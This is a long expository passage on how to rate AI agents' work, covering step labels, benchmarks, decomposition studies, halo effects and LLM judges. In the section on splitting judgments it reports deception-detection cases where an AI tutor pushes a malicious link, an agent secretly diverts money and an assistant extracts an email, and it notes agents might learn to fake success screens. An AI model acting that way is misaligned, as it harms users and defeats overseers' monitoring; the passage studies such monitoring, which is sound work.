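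Misreading the date barely lowers the chance of success for an agent that always rereads it before deciding, but it removes most of that chance for a careless agent. The careless agent's chance then falls only a little further when it reasons faithfully from the wrong date. A rater looking for the fault would want to label the misreading, and rating steps for correctness puts the label there.

Lucky guesses are common enough to matter. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a collection of solutions to olympiad-level problems in which 51.8% of the solutions with a right answer contained invalid reasoning. *ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that stumbled on the answer during eight turns of irrelevant searches and got a perfect score for its result. The paper distinguishes this from a principled recovery, in which the agent learns from a failed attempt and changes its approach.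 Across the paper's runs, an LLM judge's ratings of process quality had a correlation of 0.466 with success at the task, so a good process is only moderate evidence of a good result.

Endorsing a step is different from judging that it raised V, as the fruitless email search shows. In mathematics, the situation after a step depends only on what the model has written, but at the refund desk it also depends on what the search tool returns, so the change in V is partly luck. A sensible search that finds nothing can lower V because the case now looks harder, but an overseer who judges the search before seeing the reply would still approve it.

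An auditor who has to show that the agent followed procedure needs compliance ratings. Value gain ratings would be more useful to a developer deciding which mistake to fix first, since a frequent mistake that the agent always repairs can wait. Endorsement ratings suit steps that nobody can undo, such as sending money, because the shop can ask for the rating before the step takes effect.

### Steps that follow an error

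Once an agent makes a mistake, it is hard to judge whether later steps that rely on it are correct. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) treats the correctness of those steps as ill-defined, so it labels the whole stretch from the start to each step instead. Every stretch that includes the first error therefore counts as wrong. Zhang and colleagues discard the steps after the first one labeled incorrect. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) labels those steps too, marking a step incorrect if it builds on the error and correct if it fixes the error or starts a sound new approach.

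Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, apply a similar rule to agents. Their benchmark, released in March 2026, contains 1,000 trajectories from five models on 200 tasks. The tasks cover questions answered from Wikipedia (HotpotQA), web research (GAIA), sequences of tool calls (BFCL) and customer service (τ²-bench). People labeled all 8,509 steps on a three-point scale:

- +1: the step is correct and clearly advances the task.
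- 0: the step is reasonable but has little or no effect, as when a valid web address returns an error.
- −1: the step is incorrect or harmful, which includes breaking a policy or repeating a failed action unchanged.

These labels combine several meanings. A +1 requires both correctness and progress, while a −1 can mean a false statement, a broken rule or a wasted repetition. LLM judges are also instructed to avoid hindsight, which adds a condition from endorsement. A developer who sees only a −1 can't tell which standard the step failed.

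Two experts labeled each trajectory independently, then resolved their differences by discussion. They agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.767. Both had access to official solutions and to labels from three language models, which may have made them more likely to choose the same answers. To test this, Fan and colleagues had a separate group label 100 trajectories without the models' labels. This group matched the original labels on 84.06% of steps. The five-point drop is small but leaves room for some influence. The experts were not just copying the models, since the final labels agreed with each model on only 67% to 72% of steps.

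Under the benchmark's error-propagation rule, a mistake also makes every later step that depends on it a −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. If each unit in the headphones case took one step, the labels would be +1, +1, −1, −1 and −1, because the refund and the reply both depend on the wrong policy decision. One mistake would make 60% of the steps −1, whereas it failed only one of the five units when each had its own standard.

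| Tasks | Incorrect steps, successful trajectories | Incorrect steps, failed trajectories | Average steps, successful | Average steps, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 14.0% | 64.6% | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| GAIA | 12.4% | 62.6% | 4.0 | 7.8 |
| BFCL | 3.8% | 31.9% | 11.5 | 9.6 |
| τ²-bench | 8.0% | 48.0% | 12.6 | 15.8 |

The labels can't support Fan and colleagues' conclusion that failure comes from an accumulation of mistakes rather than a single one. Their evidence is the high shares in failed trajectories, but a single early error that the agent never corrects would produce the same high share, because the rule copies the error's label onto everything that depends on it. The shares measure how long errors last as well as how many there are.

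Even in successful trajectories, between 3.8% and 14.0% of the steps were incorrect. Presumably some of these errors were repaired and others did not affect the result, but the percentages do not distinguish between the two.

### Giving up early

The rule can also favor agents that stop early. Of the five models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps. Fan and colleagues found that it tended to stop early on difficult tasks, before more errors could accumulate.

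Suppose one refund agent understands the request, finds the order, wrongly says it cannot apply the policy, and stops. Its labels are +1, +1 and −1, so 67% of its steps are correct, compared with 40% for the agent that went on to pay out. Both failed, and the difference comes mostly from where they stopped. The agent that quit partly deserves its higher score, because it did not give away 80 dollars. But if the customer does qualify, an agent that quits would score higher than one that makes an early mistake, takes several steps that depend on it, and then recovers.

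The benchmark therefore also reports first-error accuracy, the share of trajectories in which an LLM judge picks the same first −1 step as the human labels or correctly finds no error. Each trajectory counts once, regardless of its length or how many steps inherit the mistake. The best judge, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview with reasoning on, labeled 81.6% of steps correctly, but its first-error accuracy was only 65.8%.

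Fan and colleagues present the measure as a remedy for the early-stopping effect, but it scores the judges rather than the agents. A company that wants to compare agents fairly could count separate mistakes, leaving out later steps that are wrong only because of an earlier mistake, and report the completion rate alongside that count. The first error does not always decide the outcome, which matters when assigning blame for a failure.

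### Choosing among several attempts

One practical test of step labels is whether they help to pick the best of several attempts. Fan and colleagues had five LLM judges choose among eight attempts at each task in a set of GAIA tasks. With the outcome verdict alone, a judge took the first attempt it considered successful. It could also choose by the number or share of +1 steps, or use the step labels to choose among only the attempts it considered successful. The table shows the percentage of tasks for which the chosen attempt was right.

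| Judge | Outcome verdict | Outcome, then steps | Share of +1 steps | Number of +1 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 37.7 | 43.4 | 47.2 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 35.9 | 50.9 | 49.1 | 45.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2 | 49.1 | 45.3 | 37.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 56.6 | 64.2 | 54.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 56.6 | 58.5 | 54.7 | 49.1 |

Step labels alone beat the outcome verdict only for the two Qwen judges, whose outcome verdicts were poor. Combining step labels with the outcome verdict beat the verdict alone for all five judges. The share of +1 steps also worked better than the number of +1 steps for every judge, probably because a count favors long attempts.

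The gains are less impressive against a majority vote among the eight answers, which needs no judge and was right for 49.1% of tasks. The combined method beat the vote with three judges, tied with one and lost with one. At least one of the eight answers was right for 77.4% of tasks, so every method failed to pick a correct answer on many tasks where one was available. The sample is also small. All the percentages fit a set of 53 tasks, so the gain from 56.6% to 64.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking amounts to four tasks.

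Fan and colleagues then repeated the combined method without error propagation, so the judge assessed each step independently. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 49.1% to 52.8%, but DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking fell from 64.2% to 50.9% and Gemini from 58.5% to 52.8%. Both of these stronger judges did worse than with their outcome verdicts alone, probably because propagated labels show whether an attempt recovered from its mistake or built on it, and that difference matters for the final answer.

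The same property makes propagated labels misleading as a count of mistakes. A shop that wants to know how often its agent misapplies the policy needs the separate unit ratings. Propagated labels are more useful for choosing among draft replies, which the shop can discard, than among refunds it has already paid.

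## When splitting a judgment makes it more accurate

Separate unit ratings are useful to the refund shop only if its raters get them right. A rater who answers five questions can make a mistake on each one, so splitting a judgment can make the result more or less accurate, depending on how large the mistakes are and how they combine. Psychologists and forecasters studied this problem long before anyone rated AI agents, often by asking people to estimate quantities.

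### Three conditions

Suppose a publisher wants to know the yearly circulation of a new magazine about raising exotic animals. Most people would say they have no idea, yet they would happily place the number between 1,000 and 100 million. They might do better still by guessing how many households there are, what share keep exotic animals and what share of those would buy the magazine, and then multiplying. The magazine is an example from *Judgmental Decomposition* by MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), who set three conditions for such a split to succeed:

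1. The whole is hard to judge directly.
2. People judge each part with less error, relative to its size, than they judge the whole.
3. The errors on the parts do not have strong positive correlations.

Splitting a judgment helps when the whole is hard to judge, because otherwise there is little error to remove. Most people who know the distance to the sun know it as a single figure, and working it out from parts would only introduce mistakes. The parts also have to be easier to judge than the whole. Someone who knows nothing about subscription rates gains nothing by guessing one. Finally, the errors in the parts need a chance to cancel out. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44), but if one is 20% too high and the other 20% too low, the product is only 4% too low.

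A refund desk supervisor who rates a whole case has to weigh the policy, the payment and the closing message at once. Checking whether the payment matches the decision only requires comparing two records, so the parts look easier to judge than the whole. But the errors in the ratings may not be independent if one supervisor reads the chat and then rates all five units.

### Ten quantities

MacGregor and Armstrong tested their idea on 280 people, who made 1,078 estimates of ten quantities. They randomly assigned people to estimate quantities either directly or in parts. The *error ratio* is the estimate divided by the true value, or the true value divided by the estimate if the estimate is too low. A ratio of 1 is perfect, and 10 means the estimate is either ten times the true value or a tenth of it. The table gives the average ratio (the geometric mean) for each quantity.

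| Quantity | True value | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| US bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 |
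| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Pairs of men's pants made per year | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 |

Splitting reduced the error on five of the six large quantities and increased it on three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on the large quantities as roughly 20-fold, but this overstates it, because they subtracted one error ratio from the other and took the median of the six differences, 19.78. Dividing the ratios instead gives a median gain of about fourfold, ranging from a 50-fold gain on car accidents to a small loss on *TV Guide*. On the median small quantity, splitting increased the error by about half.

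The wheat question met all three conditions. The question about Argentine immigrants was also hard to answer directly, but people's estimates of its parts varied as widely as their estimates of the whole, and the errors were not independent. One part was the population of the United States, and the median estimate was off by a factor of nearly two.

Splitting mostly prevented wildly wrong estimates, but it did not make close estimates more common. Across all ten quantities, 9.0% of the estimates made in parts came within 10% of the true value, compared with 10.9% of the direct estimates.

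The refund shop can infer little from the size of these gains, because splitting helped most with huge numbers, which people find hard to picture, and a supervisor's score out of five can't be wrong by a factor of 93. The number of car accidents also has a true value, whereas two reasonable people may disagree about how courteous a message is. The three conditions still apply, since they concern the sizes of errors and how they are related, and ratings of quality have errors too. But shops usually average such ratings or require every unit to pass, and errors combine differently under those rules than when people multiply.

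### Averages and all-pass verdicts

Suppose a rater scores k units, the error in each score has variance s, and the errors on any two units have correlation r. The total of the k errors then has variance ks + k(k − 1)rs, where the second term comes from the links between pairs of errors. Dividing the total by k gives the mean, and divides the variance by k²:

variance of the mean = s(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

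For the five refund units, with s set to 1, the formula gives these values:

| Correlation between errors (r) | Variance of the mean | Number of independent ratings that would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 1.1 |

When the errors in a rater's answers have a correlation of 0.9, averaging the answers to five questions is hardly more accurate than using one. Adding questions doesn't solve this, because the variance of the average never falls below the correlation times the variance of a single answer. At a correlation of 0.5, even fifty questions would only reduce the variance to 0.51 times that of a single answer.

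Splitting a judgment makes it more accurate if the mean of the unit scores has a lower error variance than a holistic rating. If the supervisor's overall score and each of five unit scores have an error variance of 1, the mean of the five is more accurate at any correlation between their errors below 1. But if the shop words its units so vaguely that each score has an error variance of 2, a correlation of 0.5 gives the mean an error variance of 1.2, and the overall score is more accurate.

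Rater errors do more damage when the verdict requires every unit to pass. If a rater judges each of five units correctly 95% of the time and the mistakes are independent, all five judgments are right with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%. A faultless case therefore has a 23% chance of failing. The rule does catch most bad work. The headphones case has one wrong unit, so it would pass by mistake only if the rater missed that fault and also passed the other four units, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.95⁴, or 4%. To pass 95% of faultless cases, the rater would have to be right about 99% of the time on every unit, so the choice of aggregation rule affects how accurate the unit ratings have to be.

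Correlation between errors has the opposite effect here, making it more likely that all five judgments are right. If the rater's mistakes all fell on the same cases, all five would be right 95% of the time. But that is no reason to want correlated errors, since a rater whose five answers are always all right or all wrong is in effect giving one overall judgment.

### The halo effect

Errors on different units are often correlated because of the *halo effect*, in which a rater's general impression influences the ratings of particular features. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920. A supervisor who likes the friendly closing message in the headphones chat may rate the policy decision more leniently.

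The halo effect is hard to measure because good features also occur together in reality. A pupil who organizes an essay well probably develops its ideas well too. Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2012), in *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring*, separated the halo effect from real links between traits using 2,000 pupils' essays. Each of four groups of 40 raters scored one trait (development of ideas, organization, voice or the conventions of writing), and a fifth group of 40 scored all four. Because all the groups scored the same essays, any real link between the traits should appear in both the single-trait and the four-trait scores.

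When separate raters scored each trait, the correlations between traits ranged from 0.42 to 0.63. When the same raters scored all four traits, the correlations ranged from 0.55 to 0.75, and the correlation for each of the six pairs rose by 0.12 to 0.17. Raters who scored all four traits also agreed less with one another. For voice, the correlation between two raters' scores was 0.47 when they scored only voice and 0.39 when they scored all four traits. Lai and colleagues did not assign raters to groups at random, and the groups differed in age, but the increase is consistent enough to make halo the most likely explanation. These correlations between scores can't be used as r in the formula because they include the real links between traits.

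Using separate raters did not remove the whole problem. In a statistical model, their scores for all four traits still had something in common, which Lai and colleagues thought odd. Perhaps a person who has to read an entire essay to score its organization also forms an impression of its other traits. The scores also distinguished at most two qualities, conventions and general writing ability, which had an estimated correlation of 0.85. A shop that pays for separate ratings of its agent's replies on clarity, tone, helpfulness and professionalism might likewise get little more information than one rating would provide. Ratings of whether the agent found the order and whether it issued the refund are more likely to be distinct because raters check them against different records.

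Medical schools use separate raters in the multiple mini-interview, where a candidate meets a series of interviewers for five to eight minutes each. *Using multiple mini interviews as a pre-screening tool for medical student candidates* notes that someone who does badly in one interview can start fresh in the next. The review *Best practices for interviewing applicants for medical school admissions* found good reliability and little bias, but notes that most of its findings rest on a single study each. The refund shop could likewise have one specialist rate the policy decision and another rate the closing message.

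A cheaper remedy needs only one rater, who judges one unit across many cases before moving on to the next unit. *The development and psychometric properties of a measure*, a paper on university admissions, calls this horizontal scoring and cites research showing that it reduces halo compared with finishing each application in turn. A refund specialist could rate 50 policy decisions in a row, then the 50 payments in a different order. Showing only the evidence for the unit being rated would also help, because a charming reply could not then influence the rating of the policy decision.

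Using separate raters creates a problem because some are stricter than others. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* cites a study in which about a third of the variation in ratings came from the raters' own peculiarities. If the strictest specialist always rates the policy decision, that unit will look like the agent's weakest. Rotating the specialists between units prevents this.

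With an LLM judge, the shop can ask about each unit in a separate call, so that one answer doesn't influence the next. But the same model still answers every call, so it may repeat the same kinds of mistakes, as Mohammadi's judge did in its repeated votes.

### Comparisons of whole and split ratings

The US National Institutes of Health once refused to rate grant proposals criterion by criterion, arguing that nobody had compared this method with overall ratings on scientific material. Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006) made that comparison at scientific conventions in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*. Some participants gave each talk one overall rating, while others rated it on five criteria. The split ratings had higher inter-rater reliability in four of six sessions, and the difference was statistically significant in three of them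 and in the combined data. In a second experiment, with posters, the split ratings were again more reliable, but the difference could be due to chance.

The split ratings also varied less in 35 of the 43 sessions where Arkes and his co-authors compared the two methods. This is weak evidence, because combining five numbers tends to reduce the spread whether or not the judgments are good. Nobody knew how good the talks really were, so the experiments show that splitting improved agreement but can't show whether it improved accuracy.

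Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments*, had people rate colleges and job applicants. Ratings combined from separate scores followed the facts about each college more closely than overall ratings did. This was partly inevitable, since the separate scores were ratings of those same facts. A better test is whether the ratings match people's choices between pairs of colleges. The combined ratings matched these choices better than overall ratings did with a set of 10 colleges, but not with a set of 60. Participants preferred to give overall ratings in all three studies, so a company that introduces unit ratings should expect some complaints.

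Some of the largest reported gains come from LLM judges. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built *RubricsTree*, a collection of more than 100 yes-or-no criteria for agents that give personal health advice. A panel led by a physician developed the criteria from 4,000 real user questions, and a language model selects the ones that apply to each question. The researchers measured how closely the resulting scores agreed with those of six other experts. The intraclass correlation, for which 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.876 for *RubricsTree* and 0.291 for an existing judge that rated answers against general principles. On individual criteria, kappa was 0.787 for *RubricsTree* and 0.431 for the existing judge.

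The same researchers then corrupted the information that the health agent received, for example by replacing a user's real blood pressure readings with false ones. A good judge should score the resulting answers lower. Depending on the type of question, *RubricsTree* did so for 97% to 100% of answers based on false health data, while the older judge did so for 49% to 58%, which is about the rate expected by chance. The older judge gave the worse answers a higher average score in 9 of the 16 combinations of question type and corruption.

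The result can't be credited to splitting alone, because *RubricsTree* also contains a great deal of medical knowledge that the older judge lacked, and the experiment did not test a holistic judge with that knowledge. Also, only one of the six panelists was an experienced physician. Still, the result fits the three conditions, because it is much easier to judge whether an answer cites the user's actual readings than whether it is good advice.

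In *EVALET* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), an LLM judge picks out the passages of a text that matter for a criterion, labels what each one does and marks it as good or bad. Ten people with experience of building on language models reviewed horror stories and advertisements written by a model, using this tool for one task and a version with overall scores and explanations for another. They found an average of 3.4 problems with the judge's evaluations when they saw verdicts on individual passages, and 2.3 when they saw only overall verdicts. These counts include any verdict that a participant disagreed with, so some may not be mistakes.

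They were no better at finding faults in the texts, with an average of 2.7 against 3.6, a difference that could be due to chance. Several said they lost sight of the "bigger picture", such as a story's structure and coherence. The judge had a similar weakness. Its share of good passages predicted which of two answers people preferred 80.1% of the time, compared with 75.5% for overall scores, but this measure gave a trivial passage as much weight as a decisive one. When one model gave a harmless answer to a question about how to stab a balloon, the judge marked several of the answer's sentences as harmful. Kim and colleagues recommend correcting the verdicts on passages first and then returning to the whole text.

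### Step-by-step fact-checking

Splitting has a poorer record in studies where researchers know the right answers and can measure accuracy directly. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025), 233 people judged ten claims as true or false with the help of source documents and an AI system. Each claim consisted of three smaller ones. For example, one combined the claims that the General Agreement on Trade in Services is a treaty, that it extends the trading system to services, and that all members of the World Trade Organization are parties to it.

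Two groups judged each claim as a whole, and two checked the three parts first. Everyone then saw the AI system's verdict, which was right for seven of the ten claims, and they could change their answer. The table gives the share of correct final answers. The last two columns average the results He and colleagues report for the individual claims.

| Group | All ten claims | AI right (7 claims) | AI wrong (3 claims) |
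|---|---|---|---|
| Whole claim | 71% | 86% | 34% |
| Whole claim, with the AI's steps shown at the end | 67% | 86% | 24% |
| Parts first, with the AI's steps shown at the end | 66% | 80% | 34% |
| The same, and also rating each document's usefulness | 62% | 74% | 32% |

He and colleagues conclude that checking parts first can help when the AI system gives bad advice. On the three misleading claims, people who checked parts first were ten points more accurate than people who judged the whole claim and then saw the AI's steps. But they were no more accurate on those claims than people who saw only the AI's verdict, and they were less accurate on the rest.

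The results fit the three conditions. People who checked the parts judged 73% of them correctly, barely above the best group's 71% on whole claims. This comparison is rough because the whole-claim answers came after the AI's advice. A claim is true only if all its parts are true, so this is an all-pass verdict. If the errors were independent, people would judge all three parts correctly only 0.73³, or 39%, of the time. The half of the participants who judged the parts most accurately got 70% of the claims right, and the other half got 58%. Even the more accurate half only matched the people who never split the claims, and its members may simply have been better fact-checkers.

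Extra work could have reduced accuracy too. People who also rated every document reported significantly more mental effort than any other group and performed worst. Asking a tired rater to answer three sub-questions about each of five units may produce less accurate ratings than asking one question.

### Defects that reviewers miss

A holistic judgment of an agent's work may be worth splitting if it is hard enough that people often get it wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote short Python programs with a coding agent and handed in each one when they were satisfied. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's first version contained a silent defect, one that the supplied automatic checks did not reveal. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions.

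Of 71 such programs, participants repaired 28 and handed in 43 with the defect. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a reviewer's confidence would have been a poor guide to which programs needed a second look. Time spent was a better guide, as participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the programs they repaired and 5.8 minutes on the others.

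Most participants did check the work, but often they checked the wrong thing. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues followed all 71 programs through the review:

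- In 6 cases, participants relied on the supplied checks alone.
- In 23, they added only a general check, such as asking the agent to look over its own code.
- In 40, they tested something specific to the task. This produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases, and they recognized it in 30 and repaired it in 26.

Participants repaired the remaining two programs without such a test.

The experiment had no group with a list of units to check, so it can't show how many more defects such a list would have caught, but it suggests where one could help. In the billing task, a unit such as "refunds reduce the balance" would have directed a reviewer who made only general checks toward the fault, provided that whoever wrote the list had thought of refunds. In the five cases, across all the tasks, where participants had the evidence in front of them but didn't see the problem, they may also have needed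 the expected result. A better unit for the billing task is therefore "a charge and an equal refund leave a balance of zero".

The share of silent defects repaired also varied widely by task, from 8% for one program to 75% for the billing program. Splitting a judgment helps less where reviewers already find most faults.

### When to expect a gain

MacGregor and Armstrong advise running a small trial with about 20 people before splitting a judgment. If the participants' estimates of the whole vary less than their estimates of the parts, or less than the results of combining those parts, it is better to keep judging the whole. Raters who agree may all be wrong, so the refund shop can improve on this trial by also checking ratings against right answers. A senior specialist can establish those answers for a sample of old cases, after which some raters judge each case as a whole and others judge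 the five units.

Splitting should help most on cases where the overall verdicts are often wrong, such as a customer who returns three items from two orders under different policies. A refund for one item with a clear date probably needs no splitting. Raters should also be clearly more accurate on each unit than on the case as a whole. If they are not, the unit may need better evidence or a sharper standard, and if that fails, the shop should drop the unit or judge it together with a neighboring unit. If mistakes on different units keep occurring in the same cases, the shop should try separate raters or horizontal scoring before adding more units.

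Whether splitting helps also depends on how the shop will use the ratings. A few independent mistakes do little harm to an average, but if every unit has to pass, one mistake is enough to fail a faultless case. If supervisors already pass 90% of faultless cases with a single overall judgment, raters have to be right about 98% of the time on each of the five units to match them.

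## When splitting a judgment makes it worse

The 98% figure assumes that a refund case is good whenever all five units pass. If that is false, raters can be right about every unit and still wrong about the case. Splitting can also make raters too lenient, lead them to agree on a wrong answer, or give them more to check than they can manage. Each problem affects the ratings differently, so the shop can tell which one it has.

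### The split leaves out the deciding question

Splitting a judgment replaces one question with several. If none of them settles the original question, even perfect answers don't help. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, where people and a language model shared the work on difficult questions.

Xu and colleagues selected 191 questions from eight sets, taking those on which GPT-5-mini was least confident. They used 69 for tuning and the other 122 for testing. The model split each question into subtasks, about nine on average, answered them and stated its confidence in each answer. When its confidence was below 0.8, which happened about a fifth of the time, a person also had to answer the subtask. The model then combined everything into a final answer.

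The table gives the number of correct answers in the test. "People alone" means the majority answer of people who worked on the whole question without help.

| Question set | Content | Questions | People alone | Model alone | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | Facts to look up and link | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| QuALITY | Long stories | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Specialist academic questions | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
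| BIG-Bench | Puzzles and reasoning | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Hidden Agenda | Detecting deception | 7 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| SHADE-Arena | Detecting deception | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Web of Lies | Detecting deception | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 |

Compared with people alone, splitting raised accuracy by 10 percentage points on FACTS Search (two questions), 25 on QuALITY (four questions) and 18 on Humanity's Last Exam (two questions). The FACTS Search questions suit splitting because each links several facts that a person can look up separately. People contributed almost nothing to the gain on QuALITY, since the model answered 99.5% of the subtasks itself and got no more questions right than it did without splitting.

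The three deception sets come closest to judging an agent's work. Each question is whether an AI assistant's behavior in a conversation or a record of actions is suspicious. When the judgment was split into parts, all 17 answers were wrong. Guessing would have got about half of them right, so splitting must have led to final answers that no longer addressed the question.

The subtasks show how this happened. In one Hidden Agenda conversation, an AI tutor tries to get the user to click a malicious link while they talk about gardening. The model split the job of judging this into ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. In a SHADE-Arena record, an agent secretly moves money to an unauthorized account, and the model produced 14 subtasks about things like spreadsheet columns and payment checks. Neither list included a question about whether the assistant was deceiving anyone.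 The model was still confident because the subtasks were easy, so it sent almost none of them to people (4% for Hidden Agenda and 2.3% for SHADE-Arena).

Some of the BIG-Bench logic puzzles failed in a similar way. The model translated each character's statement into formal logic with a confidence of 1.00, but none of the subtasks was to solve the puzzle. That left the solving to the final combination step, which was done without human help.

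All of the net loss came from the deception sets. On the other 105 questions, the number of correct answers rose slightly, from 34 to 36. The samples are small, and Xu and colleagues tested only one model and one way of splitting, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But even with small samples, ten gardening questions clearly can't expose a malicious link. Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model to write subtasks about the assistant's conduct, such as whether each part of the conversation fits its stated goal, but they have not tested this yet.

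The refund shop's five units have the same kind of gap, because none of them covers whether the person in the chat is the customer. Suppose a thief takes over a customer's account and asks for a refund to a new card. The agent understands the request, finds the order, applies the 30-day limit correctly, pays what it decided to pay and reports this truthfully. All five units pass even though the thief gets the money. Mohammadi's simulated refund desk avoids this by requiring the agent to verify the customer.

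If every unit of a case passes but a specialist who reads the whole case would reject it, that is a sign that splitting has made the judgment worse. The shop can look for such gaps before rating starts by imagining a case with full marks and asking how it could still have gone wrong.

### The quality belongs to the whole

A missing question is easy to add if somebody can write it as a self-contained question, but this is harder for qualities that depend on how the parts fit together. Every sentence of a refund agent's reply can be true, polite and relevant, while the whole reply is four times too long for a simple request. Paragraphs can also contradict each other, with one treating the refund as settled and the next treating it as pending. Risk can also build up over many cases. A customer who returns worn clothes every week may qualify for each refund, and the pattern is visible only in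 the full list of returns.

Manipulation can also spread over many messages. In some of the Hidden Agenda conversations, the assistant steers the user toward giving it a researcher's email address. When Xu and colleagues compared unaided answers to whole questions, people caught cases of this kind of manipulation that the model missed. They suggest showing people the full conversation with the suspicious passages highlighted, so that raters get some structure but can still follow the conversation.

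In *Indeterminacy in the Use of Preset Criteria for Assessment and Grading* (2009), the education researcher D. Royce Sadler argued that no list of criteria fixed in advance can cover everything that goes into a judgment of quality. A marker may find a piece of work brilliant although it doesn't excel on every criterion, or mediocre although it does well on all of them. A work can also have a merit or flaw that nobody listed, and the marker may not realize it matters until they read the work. A longer list doesn't solve this, because the criteria start to overlap and the next piece of work may raise something new.

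The shop can reply that its list doesn't have to be final. It can add a criterion whenever a case exposes a gap, and keep an overall rating beside the unit ratings. This is a good answer in practice, but by giving it the shop accepts much of Sadler's argument, since the overall rating is meant to catch what the list misses.

How much a list of criteria misses depends on the work. In *iOSWorld*, Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026) gave agents 133 tasks on a simulated iPhone, such as booking a restaurant or matching a food order to a bank charge. An LLM judge scored each run against the task's 4 to 13 criteria and also passed or failed it overall. The share of runs that met every criterion was within about 2.3 percentage points of the share that passed overall. The lists seem to have covered nearly everything that success required, although the judge gave both verdicts in the same response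 and may have made them agree.

The match is much looser when quality is a matter of degree. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of ratings that three experts had given to the same answers. The experts scored how well each answer followed its instructions overall, and marked each instruction as followed or not. The comparison used *Kendall's tau*, which measures how consistently two sets of scores put pairs of items in the same order. A tau of 1 means the same order every time, and 0 means no relationship. The overall scores and the shares of instructions followed had a tau of just over 0.5. Part of the disagreement arises because the share counts a trivial instruction as much as an essential one, which better weights could correct. The rest may be rater error or something missing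 from the list of instructions.

At the refund desk, a list should work well for the payment, because the policy defines the right payment. It will be less complete for the closing message. The shop can test whether the list is missing something by having specialists rate some cases overall without seeing it. If cases with identical unit ratings keep getting very different overall ratings, and the specialists agree on which are better, something is missing. The shop should add a unit for it if the specialists can name it, and otherwise keep the overall rating and give it some weight.

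### Evidence from single steps makes a judge lenient

Splitting up the evidence can make judgments worse even if the criteria are good. Jang and colleagues compared two LLM judges that used the same criteria on the same runs. One saw the whole trajectory. The other saw each step separately, with one screenshot, the agent's action and its reasoning, and listed the criteria that were now met. A criterion counted as met for the whole run if this judge found evidence for it at any step.

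People had graded 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6 on the same 1,094 criteria.

| | Whole-trajectory judge | Per-step judge |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria passed that people failed | 79 | 188 |
| Agreement with people on criteria | 86% | 81% |
| Kappa on criteria | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Kappa on task success | 0.77 | 0.61 |

On average, the per-step judge found 83% of a task's criteria met, while people found 70% met. Of the about 360 criteria that people considered unmet, the per-step judge wrongly passed more than half and the whole-trajectory judge about a fifth.

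The any-step rule causes this leniency because it gives the judge a new chance to make a mistake at every step. Suppose the judge wrongly sees evidence for an unmet criterion with probability p at each step, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that it passes the criterion somewhere in a run of n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Opus 4.6 took about 34 steps per task. If p is only 2%, the formula gives 1 − 0.98³⁴, or about 50%, so a judge that is right 98% of the time at each step could pass half of the unmet criteria. Real mistakes are not independent, since a misleading screen often stays in view for several steps, but the calculation shows how a very small error rate per step can lead to many wrong passes.

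The rule also ignores whatever happens after the evidence appears. An agent may fill in a booking form and never submit it, or complete a task and then undo it. In one *iOSWorld* run, GPT-5.4 correctly reported the fare and arrival time for a ride but stopped before pressing the final button to request it. A screenshot from just before that point looks much like success. An agent trained on such ratings might learn to produce screens that look like success.

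The per-step judge did fail fewer of the criteria that people passed. Its overall accuracy implies about 20 such mistakes, while the whole-trajectory judge made 69. It could therefore be useful as a first pass to find the moments when a criterion may have been met, with a second judge checking whether the result lasted. Requiring evidence at every step instead would not help, because no agent has finished its work at the first step and almost nothing would pass.

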